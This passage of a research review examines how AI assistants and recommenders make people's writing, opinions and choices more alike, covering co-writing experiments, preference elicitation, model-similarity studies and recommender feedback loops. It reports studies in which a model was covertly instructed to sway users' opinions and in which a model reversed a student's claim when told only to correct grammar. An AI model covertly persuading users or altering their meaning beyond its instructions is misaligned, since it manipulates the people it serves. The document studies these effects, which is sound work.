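The option to work alone prevents a complete collapse. Anyone whose squared distance from the average is greater than $\Gamma$ would rather do the task themselves than accept an average result. In the travel example, this is everyone more than 1.1 hours from the average, or 27% of travellers. If outputs came close to collapsing, these people would stop using the AI, and their own plans would bring variety back into the training data. In simulations, this produced a cycle. The AI improved for unusual users, they returned to it, and outputs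 began to converge again. The protection weakens if unusual users forget how to do the task.

Making it easier for people to communicate their preferences to the AI can restore all the variety, but only if the effort required falls fast enough. Castro and colleagues also construct a case in which it falls towards zero too slowly. Once the AI's model of the population has narrowed to a single preference, it gives no weight to any signal from users, so later improvements in the interface make no difference.

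Adding human-made examples to the training data also helps, but how much depends on whose examples they are. The variance of outputs settled at 0.57 of the original with data from the most unusual 1% of people, but at only 0.05 with data from the most typical 50%.

The fall in variety in a single round needs only two main assumptions, that explaining takes effort and that the AI fills the gaps with whatever minimizes average error. The collapse also requires each round's outputs to replace the earlier data, and Castro and colleagues cite research in which models did not collapse when AI-made data accumulated alongside the original human data. It further requires the effort of communicating a preference to grow without limit as the description gets more precise. That assumption is reasonable for a writing style, but someone choosing between three hotels can state a preference exactly in two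 words.

The model also assumes that the AI learns nothing from how much effort someone makes. Only people with unusual tastes explain themselves in the model, so a long message is a sign that the average answer won't suit the user. An AI that used this signal would pull these users less towards the default. The model further assumes that users know how the AI will respond and that their tastes never change. It therefore shows how the outputs people receive could become more alike while their preferences stay the same.

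### Writing with suggestions

Experiments on writing can test whether people's opinions change too. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. Whenever the others paused, they saw text suggested by a version of GPT-3, a model now long out of date. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

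Participants who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and accepted only 11.5% in full, so the effect wasn't just from accepting whole sentences to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistants shifted the opinions in posts by an average of 0.38 among participants who took less than 160 seconds, and by 0.20 even among those who took four to six minutes.

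Later in the session, participants answered a survey without suggestions. About 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant answered that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group ($d$ = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted answers by a similar amount in the other direction ($d$ = 0.19). Because the assistant was no longer present, these answers are better evidence that people's opinions changed than accepting a default would be. But participants took the survey within minutes of using the assistant, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted. In the Value Compass experiment, the shifts had almost disappeared one task later.

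Each assistant shifted its users' opinions in a common direction. Jakesch and colleagues did not test whether opinions also became less spread out, but a rough calculation suggests that the spread barely changed. If "no", "undecided" and "yes" count as −1, 0 and 1, the control group's answers had a variance of 0.68. The size of the effect implies that about 25% of the favourable assistant's group answered "no", which gives a variance of 0.66. Two companies whose assistants leaned in opposite directions would push their two groups of users apart.

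Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, directly measured how much people's answers varied. They had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The researchers did not tell it to favour either country, but its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival.

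Suggestions made essays by people from the same country more alike, by 0.26 standard deviations for Indians and 0.33 for Americans. Indian and American essays also became more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. This shift was mostly towards American writing. Suggestions brought Indian essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to American essays written without suggestions, and American essays 0.12 closer to Indian essays written without them.

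The suggestions affected how people wrote about a topic as well as which topic they chose. A program that guessed the writer's country from an email requesting leave was right 82.9% of the time for unaided emails but only 60% for those written with suggestions. Unaided essays about Diwali mentioned details such as the worship of the goddess Laxmi, while assisted ones tended to describe sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

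The evidence that suggestions changed which favourites people named is weaker. Sushi appeared in none of the 24 unaided Indian food essays and in three of the 36 assisted ones. If suggestions had no effect, all three sushi essays would still fall in the assisted group about one time in five. Christmas was hardly more common with suggestions (13.9%) than without (12.5%). The statistical tests of similarity treat every pair of essays as independent, but each essay belongs to dozens of pairs, so the results look more certain than they are. The AI supplied roughly half the text in the assisted essays, so some of the similarity is its own wording. Agarwal and colleagues didn't ask people afterwards what they really liked.

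*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain how suggestions have these effects. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of them writing with an opinionated assistant. Participants often saw suggestions before they had worked out what to say, and they switched from thinking of ideas to checking whether they agreed with the AI's. One described the suggestions as "more like a default". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants felt in control because they could always delete the text.

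This standard is easy to meet, because many different people can agree with a sentence that few of them would have written. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. People who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even when the researchers excluded text that people had accepted directly. A shared assistant could therefore give people the same considerations even if they reject its sentences.

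In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that had not been told to favor any opinion. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 had it write much of their essay. These essays were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than those of the control group, who had no AI, and they were clustered together in meaning. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the control group. This resembles the trade-off in Castro and colleagues' model, where people accept a worse fit to save effort.

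When essays on a divisive question are neutral, the positions they state vary less. But people chose how much to use the AI, and those with no strong view may have been the most willing to let it write for them. If so, some of the neutrality was there before they used it. Essays by people who used the AI little or not at all resembled the control group's.

### Asking before suggesting

A simple alternative is to ask for the person's own answer first and then show a suggestion, so that they have something to compare it with. People also tend to stick to a view once they have stated it, which is why Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking for opinions before the writing task.

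People sometimes change their answers to match an AI's even when they have answered first. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's judgement and could revise their own. They switched on 33% of trials where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% where it agreed. If 60 of 100 travellers chose a museum over a hike, and an AI then recommended the museum to all of them, switching at that rate would turn a 60:40 split into 73:27 and reduce the variance from 0.24 to 0.20. People may defer less about their own holidays than about faces, since an AI trained on the faces might well be right. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's judgement before answering, so we can't tell from it how much answering first reduces the AI's influence.

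*Borrowed or kept?* describes a stricter version for writing. The AI panel stayed hidden until participants had submitted their position and an outline of three to five points. They then had to compare their outline with the AI's content. In another condition, participants could use the AI from the start. The researchers gave the AI the same instructions in both conditions, so any difference would come from the interface. They wanted to know how well participants reasoned afterwards without help, which is a separate question from whether people's positions stay varied.

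Warning people about the AI may also reduce its influence. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people relied less on autocomplete suggestions after seeing an overview of the AI's supposed values. Most of the suggestions were neutral towards those values, so people may have become warier of the tool in general instead of filtering out the suggestions they disagreed with.

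Asking first takes effort, and people the default already suits gain least from it. In the travel example, suppose everyone had to explain at least as much as the traveller who wants 6 hours. The variance of the plans would rise from a little over half that of the wishes to about three quarters, but mostly because of noise in people's explanations. The 44% of travellers whose wishes are within 35 minutes of the average would get less accurate plans than if they had said nothing. Those further from the average who would otherwise have kept the default would get more accurate plans.

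Asking people what they want before showing them suggestions can also produce non-attitudes, which are answers with no real preference behind them. A traveller who must choose a hotel area this early may pick one at random and then defend it. A "don't know yet" button that opens an explanation of the areas would help.

An early answer also gives little protection if the AI can rewrite it. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three language models revise them using an expert's comments. The students had made small changes in many different directions when revising their own drafts. The models made larger changes, all in much the same direction, and the revised essays were less diverse. This happened to some extent even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. In one of those cases, a student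 had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them, and the model reversed the claim to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

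## The alternatives people are given to compare

An assistant can show several answers and ask which one the person likes best, instead of suggesting just one. The person doesn't have to put their preferences into words, and no answer is the default. But their choice shows only how the options they were given compare with one another. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but has to choose between an apple and a banana. Neither choice would record that they wanted a mamey.

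They apply this to a chatbot user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. To learn what people prefer, developers usually sample a few replies from a language model and ask people to choose. If the model almost always writes secular replies, religious and secular users will both choose among secular replies. Their choices may show differences in how long or warm they want a reply to be, but not in whether they want it to affirm their faith.

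The Bradley–Terry model, which turns comparisons into scores, makes the problem exact. Let $x$ be a reply's position on one dimension of value, from 0 for fully secular to 1 for fully spiritual, and let $w$ be how strongly a person favours spiritual replies. If two replies are equally good in every other way, the probability that the person picks $a$ over $b$ is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w(x_a-x_b)}}$$

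When both replies have the same position, $P$ is one half whatever the value of $w$, so no number of such comparisons can reveal it. When the positions differ slightly, people's choices reveal $w$ very slowly. Statisticians measure what one comparison contributes by its Fisher information, which here is

$$I(w)=(x_a-x_b)^2\,P(1-P)$$

Suppose $w$ is 2 for religious users and −2 for secular ones. If users choose between a fully spiritual reply and a fully secular one, 88% of the religious users and 12% of the secular users pick the spiritual reply. If the two replies are only 0.1 apart, the shares are 55% and 45%, and a researcher needs about 42 times as many comparisons to estimate $w$ as precisely. A system with no information about $w$ has to infer the same preference for everyone on this dimension.

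### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested whether models leave out replies that people want. They surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They focused on two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other goes from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance. These two dimensions had stood out in a smaller, earlier study, in which about 200 people per country could write their own replies when none of the options suited them.

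Each participant in the main survey saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for help with a wedding toast or stage fright. For each request, participants chose from four replies. Two were at opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and the fourth was the default reply of Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B. Of the requests, 70% used one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. For these, the researchers scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0, and averaged each person's scores.

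People's scores varied widely within every country, and the countries were much alike. A model tuned to each country's average would therefore miss most of the variation.

The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, which newer ones have since replaced. GPT-4o classified each answer by comparing it with the balanced reply. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side, and only 41% of people had preference scores at or above the models' lowest score on each of the two dimensions. The other 59% were more traditional, or more concerned with survival values, than every model. These percentages don't measure how many people liked the models' answers.

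Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four replies to the same request, none was traditional or survival-oriented in 60–80% of cases. Their averages imply 85% for traditional values and 70% for survival values, so the share of cases without a traditional reply may be slightly above this range. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, didn't reliably help. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models wrote more traditional and survival-oriented replies in Hindi. Two Indians with the same values could therefore see different alternatives if they use different languages.

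The 41% may be too low because the main analysis left out choices of the default reply, which Americans chose 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The default was usually on the secular or self-expression side, so people who preferred that side often had two replies to choose between. Suppose 60 of 100 people want a secular reply and 40 a spiritual one. If the 60 divide equally between the default and the other secular reply, leaving out the default leaves 30 secular choices and 40 spiritual ones, so the spiritual side wrongly appears to be the majority. When Zhang and colleagues included the default, people's scores moved towards self-expression, though many people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

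Leaving out these choices also makes each person's score less reliable. If the requests were split evenly between the two dimensions, an average American's score on each would depend on fewer than three choices. People choosing at random among the three remaining replies would then have scores with a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the variation among participants could therefore be due to chance, including what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers from people who have no real opinion. The models' scores are steadier because they average over many more requests. But chance would not explain why the models all lean the same way, or why traditional replies are so rare in their answers.

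The judge is another source of error. It agreed with human labels 80–91% of the time on the survey's replies, which the researchers had chosen partly because they were clearly different. It also had to pick the more secular of two replies, so an answer slightly more secular than the balanced one scored the same as one that was far more secular. This could make the models look more extreme than they were.

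### Asking for replies that differ

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which each reply makes others of the same kind less likely to appear in the set. This need not change the average mix of replies. Suppose a quarter of a model's replies are spiritual. If it writes four independently, there is a 68% chance that at least one is spiritual. If it always writes one spiritual reply and three secular ones, the chance is 100%, although a quarter of its replies are still spiritual.

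The researchers asked a single model to write four replies at once "that represent diverse values", without saying which values. Averaged across models, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival reply from 30% to 53%. If each independent reply had the same chance of being traditional, the 15% share would imply a chance of about 4% per reply, and reaching 60% would take 23 independent replies instead of four.

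One of their test requests was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four independent replies all began "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four replies together, one welcomed the break, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested starting work for five minutes, and a fourth pointed out that life isn't all about productivity. A person's choice among these four gives some evidence of their attitude to work.

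The researchers tested whether better alternatives help a model learn. They took prompts from the PRISM dataset and collected candidate replies in three ways: independently from one model, independently from 21 models (PRISM's original replies), and from one model using negatively correlated sampling. A GPT-4o judge then picked the reply in each set that best fitted a target value. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices with several methods, including direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the judge found the smaller Llama model closer to the target value after training than before, with 50% meaning no change.

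| Target value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

More varied replies helped even with secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured. The formula for Fisher information would predict this, because a choice among four secular replies reveals little about how much someone wants a secular one. Replies from 21 models were much less useful than four deliberately different replies from a single model.

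Zhang and colleagues say the existing methods cannot learn these preferences, which is slightly too strong, since several results with independent replies are clearly above 50%. Their own method also failed in one case, when they put ten examples of survival-oriented choices in the smaller model's prompt instead of training it. The result was 43%, compared with 49% for the examples from 21 models.

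The same judge chose the preferred replies and graded the trained models. This makes the failures with independent replies more convincing, because the models couldn't learn even the judge's own consistent preferences. The successes are less convincing, because no people took part and the models may have learned the judge's mistakes. On a sample of PRISM replies, the judge was 86% accurate for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% for survival versus self-expression. The researchers acknowledge that two dimensions can't represent all human values, and that success on these two is only weak evidence that the method would work for others. Asking a model for "diverse values" leaves the choice of values to the model, so it could omit the same ones every time.

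Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. At least ten people compared replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same alternatives. In 44% of comparisons, people also explained their choice, which could reveal when two people pick the same reply for different reasons. However, the sample is more educated than the general population, and everyone had to know some English. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software.

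Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, object that Community Alignment records preferences between generic assistant replies, not the values behind them. They start from people's answers to a large international survey of values. For each of 2,000 respondents in 20 countries, a language model invents requests, then writes one reply that fits the person's answers and another that takes a contrasting position, so the alternatives differ on something the survey covered. The differences between people from the same country also remained similar to those in the survey. But nobody chose between the replies, so the researchers are assuming that people want an assistant to share the values they express in a survey. They also trained a separate model for each country they tested and checked it against the national average, which could make the answers within a country more alike.

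### Do different models give the same answers?

Collecting replies from several companies' models to get variety helped little in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. One explanation, from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), is that different models tend to give much the same answers. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026).

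Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 replies to each request from every model. They measured similarity with a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Replies from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For replies from two different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

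These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the replies should be. For reference, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of random pairs of replies, which was 0.1–0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that these pairs are mostly answers to different questions. Any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than that, whether people or models wrote them. Jiang and colleagues now describe the random pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

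Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison, between replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified such pairs in the original study's data in two ways, by grouping replies by their similarity scores and by having Claude Fable 5 label the main idea in each reply. Their median similarity was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. Between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, so a high score doesn't show that two replies make the same point.

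The models do repeat ideas, but less than the original comparison suggested. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a setting intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute Jiang and colleagues' description of the time metaphors as forming two clusters, one around a river and the other around a weaver. In the original data they re-examined, 90.2% of replies mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. Of the 750 replies they collected from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river. They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, and time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. For someone choosing among four replies, this may be no better than two clusters, since all four will often mention a river. But the rare metaphors show that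 models can produce alternatives without retraining.

Changing the instructions brought out some of that variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective ones reduced the most common idea's share of the replies they could classify from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and they didn't test whether the replies were still good.

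Neither study compared the models' answers with people's, and people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of them. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) used an existing collection of volunteers' answers to 390 prompts in 13 languages and compared them with 23 models' answers to the same prompts. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between different people.

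The models' answers were therefore more alike than the people's, though there were only about three human answers per prompt. In Basque, different people's answers were more alike than different models' answers, but some of the smaller models wrote incoherent text in languages other than English, which made their answers look varied. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the people's. Cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap in similarity between one model's answers and people's answers, but the researchers don't report the same check for answers from different models. The gap between different models' answers and people's answers was smaller and may partly reflect a shared chatbot style.

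When learning someone's preferences, the overall similarity of the options matters less than whether they differ on something the person cares about. If two condolence messages were almost identical except that one mentioned God, a religious user's choice between them would be informative. But four messages with little wording in common could all be secular, and that user couldn't express a religious preference by choosing among them. Zhang and colleagues' counts of missing values are therefore better evidence about elicitation than similarity scores are, even though the judge was imperfect.

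People can also disagree about similar options. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to compare each of 500 pairs of replies, and they often disagreed about which was better. Some of that disagreement may reflect non-attitudes, as when people pick at random between two slogans they don't care about. Reward models' scores matched average human ratings less closely on the pairs that divided people most. A fuller set of alternatives won't help if the model trained on people's choices treats disagreement as error.

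### How an extra option changes the choice

Adding an option can reveal a hidden preference, but it can also change how people choose between the existing options. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) report in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* that the retailer Williams–Sonoma sold more of its existing bread maker after it introduced a larger and more expensive one, although the old model and its price had not changed.

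Psychologists distinguish two effects of this kind. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more attractive when a more extreme one makes it the middle choice, as may have happened with the bread maker. In the decoy effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes that other option more popular. For example, a traveller may be undecided between a cheap hotel in the suburbs and an expensive one in the centre. If the assistant also shows a central hotel with the same rooms at a higher price, the first central hotel looks like better value. The Bradley–Terry model rules out both effects, because it assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the scores of those two. A system that uses it would wrongly infer that the traveller cares more about being in the centre.

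Like a shared default, a decoy shown to everyone makes choices more alike if at least half of people already chose the option it favours, but can make them more varied if few did.

Adding an option can make choices more or less alike, because the compromise effect draws people to the middle option while the extra option extends the range. Suppose half of a group of travellers choose a hotel at €100 a night and half choose one at €200. The variance of the prices they choose is 2,500. The assistant then adds a hotel at €300. If 80% now take the middle hotel and 10% take each of the others, the variance falls to 2,000. If 60% take the middle one and 20% take each of the others, it rises to 4,000. With equal shares at the two ends, the variance falls only if more than three quarters choose the middle. Some of any increase may reflect real preferences, since people who wanted the €300 hotel previously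 had no way to show it.

In Zhang and colleagues' survey, every set had a balanced reply and one on each side of it. The compromise effect may be part of the reason people's average scores centred on "balanced". If the sets had contained only the two extremes, people would have had to take sides, and the same population might have looked more divided.

An assistant can also cause these effects when it chooses the options to suit each person. Guo and colleagues built a mathematical model of shoppers who give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out in a comparison. Without AI, a shopper sees a high-quality product and a low-quality one, and buys the better product because the difference in quality stands out. Given what the shopper values, an AI assistant correctly identifies a middle-quality product as the second-best choice and shows it beside the best one. These two are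 close in quality, so the difference in price stands out, and the shopper may switch to the middle product. In some cases this leaves the shopper worse off than without AI, even though the best product is still on the list and has become cheaper.

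## Recommender systems that learn from their own recommendations

An assistant that decides which hotels to show can also learn from the one a traveller picks. If it then shows more hotels like that one, its earlier list has influenced what it learns next. Recommender systems, which suggest things like films, music and products, have worked this way for years, and researchers have studied what happens when the process repeats:

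1. The system recommends items to each user, using its current estimates of what they like.
2. Users play or buy some of these items, partly because the recommendations made them easy to find.
3. The system records what users did.
4. Developers retrain the system on these records, usually treating each play or purchase as a sign of preference.
5. The retrained system makes the next recommendations.

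The trouble starts with the retraining, because the records mix what people like with what they happened to see. Suppose a podcast app has two shows. 60% of listeners would enjoy the history show and 40% the sport show, and these tastes never change. The app shows each of 1,000 listeners one of the two at random, and they play it if they would enjoy it. It begins by showing the two equally often. After that, it shows each one in proportion to its share of the previous round's plays:

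| Round | Shown history | Shown sport | Plays of history | Plays of sport | History's share of plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| 2 | 600 | 400 | 360 | 160 | 69% |
| 3 | 692 | 308 | 415 | 123 | 77% |

By the third round, the variance of what people play has fallen from 0.24 to 0.18, although their tastes haven't changed. Total plays have risen from 500 to 538, so a company that tracked only total plays would see an improvement. The app could have found the real tastes by dividing plays by showings, since 415 plays out of 692 showings is 60% and 123 out of 308 is 40%.

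Listeners in this example can play only what the app shows them. Users of real platforms can also search, but recommendations still have a large effect on what they choose. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that recommending a title to an average Netflix user triples the probability that they watch it.

The loop can also hide differences between two people. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes one user who likes drama and horror films and another who likes drama and science fiction. If the system happens to recommend a drama to both, both rate it highly, so it recommends more dramas and gets more high ratings. Although every rating is honest, the system ends up treating the two as having the same taste because it never showed them a film they would have disagreed about.

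### A simulated community

Researchers often study these loops in simulations, where they know everyone's true tastes and can test different recommenders on the same community. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) is an influential early example.

Their simulated community has 100 users, and ten new items arrive in each round. Each user has a fixed utility for every item, which the system can't observe. Users know most of this utility in advance (98% on average). In each round, a user consumes the item with the highest value of

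$$n^{-0.8}\,P$$

where $P$ is the utility the user knows about and $n$ is the item's position in the list. Tenth place reduces an item's appeal to 16% of what it would be in first place. A user therefore picks the tenth item over the first only if they expect to like it more than six times as much. Nobody consumes the same item twice. Because these users already know nearly everything about their own tastes, the recommender influences them almost entirely through the order of the list.

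Chaney and colleagues tested four ordinary kinds of recommender. One gave everyone the most popular items, one matched items' descriptive tags to each user's tastes (content filtering), and one used the choices of people in the user's social network. The fourth used matrix factorization, which describes each user and item with a short list of numbers learned from past behaviour. For comparison, they also tested a recommender that ordered items randomly and an "ideal" one that ranked them by the user's true utility.

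They measured how alike two users' behaviour was with the Jaccard index. If $D_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ has consumed, the index is

$$J(u,v)=\frac{|D_u\cap D_v|}{|D_u\cup D_v|}$$

Two users who have each consumed ten items, five of them the same, have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes would choose many of the same items even with perfect recommendations, so Chaney and colleagues subtracted the overlap that the same pairs had under the ideal recommender. A positive result means people behaved more alike than they would have if the system had known exactly what they liked.

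The researchers paired each user with the person the system considered most similar. When they trained the recommenders once, the overlap between them rose slightly above the ideal recommender's level and then returned to it. When they retrained them every round, all the recommenders except the random one pushed the overlap above that level, and it kept rising without a matching gain in utility. They also paired users at random to test whether the whole community was becoming more alike. In these pairs, the popularity recommender increased overlap the most and content filtering the least, but all four ordinary recommenders produced more overlap than the ideal one.

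Some users lost more utility than others. With every type of recommender, users who got less utility than they would have from ideal recommendations tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour. One likely reason is that a short list of numbers describes common tastes better than rare ones, so people with rare tastes get recommendations that suit other people better. However, this is a correlation across users, and an inaccurate estimate of a user's tastes could cause both the lost utility and the extra overlap.

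### A different way of pairing users

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce these results in *Simulation as Experiment* and at first got quite different ones. They had assumed that each user should be paired with the person whose true preferences were most similar, whereas Chaney and colleagues had used the system's own estimates, which change whenever it is retrained. The difference was in one line of code among hundreds. With pairs based on true preferences, matrix factorization and content filtering made users less alike than the ideal recommender did, and the ideal recommender made them far more alike than random recommendations did.

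*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021), a related article by the same research group, used the original pairing and got results broadly like the original ones, averaged over 400 runs. The disagreement is therefore about the measure, not a mistake in the first simulation.

Both measures are reasonable, but they pair different users. One pairs users whom the system rates as similar. Because these users get similar recommendations, the measure tends to find overlap whether or not they have much in common. The other pairs users who really are similar, to whom an ideal recommender would give many of the same items. A worse recommender may miss the similarity and give them different items, in which case overlap below the ideal reflects error rather than better tailoring to each user.

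Random pairs show how much behaviour varies across a whole population, while the other two kinds of pair reveal little about it. Winecoff and colleagues' objection doesn't affect Chaney and colleagues' results for random pairs, but those results still depend on using the ideal recommender as the reference, and no real company has one.

### Separating the loop from the recommender

A recommender could make people more alike even if it never learned from its own recommendations, for example because its model of users is too simple. To isolate the effect of this feedback loop, Krauth and colleagues compared two versions of the same matrix factorization system. Both made personalized recommendations, but one learned from users' ratings of the items it had recommended, and the other learned from ratings of randomly chosen items.

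They also tested a correction called CAFL, a more elaborate form of dividing plays by showings. It gives a rating more weight when the system was unlikely to recommend that item to that user. In its simplest form, each weight is one divided by the probability of the recommendation. In the third round of the podcast example, each play of the history show would count as 1/0.692, or 1.44 plays, and each play of the sport show as 1/0.308, or 3.25. The totals would then be about 600 and 400, which match the listeners' tastes.

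Simple weighting fails if the app stops showing the sport show, because there are no plays to weight. CAFL can handle some gaps, such as a rule against recommending the same film twice, by using data from other rounds. But it still requires every item to have had some chance of being recommended to the user at some point.

The corrected system predicted ratings better than the uncorrected one in both of the simulated communities that Krauth and colleagues used, but it reduced homogenization in only one. They measured homogenization as the overlap between the items recommended to different users, averaged over all pairs of users. In a community based on real film ratings, learning from its own recommendations increased the system's overlap, and the correction reduced this effect. In a re-creation of Chaney and colleagues' community, the system that learned from random items produced more overlap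 than the one that learned from its own recommendations, and the correction also increased overlap.

Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback can sometimes reduce homogenization, and that the type of model and the amount of data can matter more than the feedback loop. A system with better data may also discover tastes that people really share. These results are compatible with Chaney and colleagues' finding that repeated training produces more overlap than ideal recommendations, because that finding uses a different comparison. But the results mean that the excess overlap can't simply be attributed to the loop.

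### More variety for each person, less for everyone

Recommendations can also broaden what each person consumes while narrowing what the population consumes. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a simulation based on 2,191 people's Amazon purchases across 1,561 product categories.

The simulation ran for 24 months, and the researchers retrained the recommenders every month. Simulated shoppers bought as many items each day as the real ones had. For each purchase, they chose from the recommender's list of 20 categories with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise they chose from a set in which 40% of the categories were popular overall, 40% came from their own past purchases and 20% were new to them.

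The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when a few categories get nearly all of them. They calculated it for each shopper and for total sales. The average individual coefficient was 11–35% lower, depending on the recommender, when shoppers always followed recommendations than when they never did, so individual shoppers' purchases were more even on average. For most recommenders, however, total sales were more concentrated, and collective diversity fell by up to 28%.

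A small example shows how both can happen. Four shoppers make ten purchases each. Every shopper has a different favourite (coffee, tea, soap or pens), buys eight of it, and also buys two bottles of vitamins. A recommender then promotes vitamins, and everyone switches to five of their favourite and five bottles of vitamins:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each shopper's purchases | 8 favourites, 2 vitamins | 5 favourites, 5 vitamins |
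| Individual Gini coefficient | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total sales of the five products | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 20 |
| Collective Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.3 |
| Jaccard index for any two shoppers | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Each shopper now divides their purchases more evenly, but all of them have moved towards vitamins, which have gone from a fifth of everyone's purchases to half. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, an earlier study of recommenders and sales, gives the same explanation. The shoppers are clearly more alike, but the Jaccard index doesn't reflect this because it records only whether someone has ever bought a product.

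The individual Gini coefficient can also be misleading, because a lower coefficient doesn't have to mean that people are exploring. The coefficient covers only the products a person has bought, so someone who buys only coffee has a coefficient of 0, the same as someone who buys 50 products equally often.

In the Amazon simulation, the effect on overlap depended heavily on the recommender. With full adoption, the average Jaccard index was 110% higher for LightGCN and 33% lower for NeuMF. LightGCN ended up recommending only the 20 most popular categories, so in effect it gave everyone the same list. NeuMF was the most accurate recommender tested, and collective diversity was about the same with full adoption as with none, so accuracy did not require making people more alike, at least in this simulation.

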